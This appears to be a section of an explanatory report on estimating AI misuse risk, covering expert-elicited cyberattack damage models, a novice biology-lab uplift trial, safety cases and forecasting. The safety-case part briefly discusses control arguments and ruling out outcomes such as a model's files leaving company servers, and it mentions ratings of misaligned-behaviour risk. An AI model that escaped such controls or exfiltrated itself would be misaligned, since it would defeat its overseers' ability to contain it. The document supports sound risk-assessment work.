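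Few records show how AI changes these values, so SaferAI relied on experts. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI from crime statistics, case studies and industry reports. They then showed the experts increasingly difficult tasks from two tests of hacking ability and asked what each value would be if attackers had an AI that could do those tasks. For every answer, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two limits. They discussed their answers in a workshop, then estimated again. To get a distribution of yearly damage, the researchers drew random values from one expert's ranges and multiplied them, repeating this many times across the experts. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method.

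Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. A model of ransomware attacks on small businesses required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight models, they had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

The ranges were wide. In the ransomware model, the human experts' average for the damage with AI was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a minority of extreme outcomes raised the average. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such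 as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower.

The experts also did not always know when to be unsure. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

In seven of the nine models, AI of the kind available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and attackers now have access to more capable AI than the study covered.

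### Testing one link in the laboratory

Experiments can replace some of these estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

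Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three of these core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

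The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

Unlike a real attacker, participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, but they also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. The models dated from mid-2025 and had no filters against misuse. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

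Whether newer models would help more depends on why the older ones didn't. If the main obstacle was manual skill, better written answers might add little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits that explanation. But in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models often quickly gave plausible but wrong answers. Homeland Security Newswire lists an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, which also found frequent bad advice. Bad advice would be less of an obstacle as models became more accurate.

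AI helped novices much more in tests on a computer than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one test of how to fix failed virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28 percent and leading experts 22 percent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves. An analyst who used the fourfold gain in the event tree as the effect of AI on laboratory work would probably have overestimated that effect for mid-2025 models. But the laboratory result would be a poor estimate of how much AI helps an attacker who already has laboratory skills and mainly needs advice.

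Before the trial's results were known, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both figures, and the trial didn't find the large benefit they expected from AI. The estimates in SaferAI's models come from a similar process, and nobody has yet checked most of them against an experiment.

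### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Regulators in several British industries require a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It addresses the threshold claim, whereas contribution analysis addresses the effect claim. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to AI. A developer would:

- describe the whole system, including its human reviewers, and where it will operate
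- turn "no catastrophe" into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's files leaving the company's servers
- justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the model
- divide the system into parts, and argue that no part is likely to cause any of those outcomes alone
- argue that the parts are also unlikely to cause them together.

A developer can attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them, possibly in an event tree. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1 percent over the period of use as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

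They distinguish four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it behaves reliably even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The novice trial could support an argument from inability, at least for the models and the kind of people it tested. Developers can no longer make that argument once models become capable enough. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons. Their case then rests on controls, so the chance that those controls share a weakness matters much more.

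The engineer Nancy Leveson objects that safety cases often leave out important dangers and that the people who assess them may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave, a British lawyer, reached a similar conclusion after investigating the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases", so that assessors would look for ways the system could fail. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a separate risk case against the developer's safety case. Regulators would fund these experts well enough to put in at least as much work as the developer. An auditor would keep checking after release and withdraw approval if an assumption failed. These measures would help with dangers the developer has overlooked, but not with those nobody has thought of.

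Developers also publish summary judgements. In 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models as "very low" in one system card and "low" in a later one. A company has little to gain by rating its own product as more dangerous, so the direction of the change is believable. Its size is unclear because the words have no agreed values. If "very low" meant one in 100,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk rose a hundredfold, but if they meant 0.9 percent and 1.1 percent, it hardly changed. The raters may also have become more cautious, or learned something that applied to the earlier model too. Outsiders could distinguish these possibilities if developers published a numerical range for each word and the evidence that caused the change.

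### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Some forecasters skip the individual links and estimate the chance of catastrophe directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave it 0.38 percent. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

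Forecasters usually settle such disputes by checking predictions against outcomes, but that won't work here. If AI causes extinction before 2100, nobody will be left to check. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters over the experts by odds of only 1.03 to 1, because both groups thought survival very likely.

Researchers can score shorter-term forecasts from the same people. The superforecasters in the tournament gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but a forecaster who misjudges how fast AI learns mathematics may still be right about whether it will kill everyone. Forecasts about steps in a risk model, such as how many novices will finish a laboratory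 task, are more useful to score because they relate more directly to how harm would occur.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a figure that looks like a measurement, and the errors do compound quickly. If each of the four values in the event tree could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 if the errors all raise or all lower it, and by about nine if they are independent.

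The calculation can also create effects that no expert believes in. SaferAI's models suggested that AI reduced the expected damage from top-level espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those for attacks without AI. For quantities, the method calculates the average as

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

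With a best guess of 10 attackers and a range of 1 to 100, the average is 23.5. If the best guess stays at 10 but the range narrows to 5–20, the average falls to 10.8. The expected damage would then drop by more than half solely because of greater confidence in the estimate.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. This worked in the ransomware model, where the human and simulated experts differed over how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do, but hardly at all over the attackers' chances of success. It worked less well across all nine models because no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so a funder can't tell from the results which factor to study first.

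The invented event tree shows what the reply can achieve when it works. Suppose a government will accept at most one extra attack per century. If there are 10 attempts a year and 40 percent of blocked attackers switch to another model, the expected rate is one extra attack every 24 years, which is too high. With two attempts a year, it is one every 120 years, which is acceptable. The decision depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows to within a factor of five, so a regulator shouldn't rely on such a model to show that a company is below the threshold.

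The effect of the safeguards is easier to establish because the number of attempts is the same with and without them. They reduce the risk by a factor of 2.4 whether there are two attempts a year or 200. Removing the weakness the safeguards share would raise this factor only to about 2.5, but reducing the share of blocked attackers who switch to another model from 40 to 10 percent would raise it to about 8. If these values are roughly right, the next million dollars would do more good spent on making other models harder to misuse than on improving the company's own filter.
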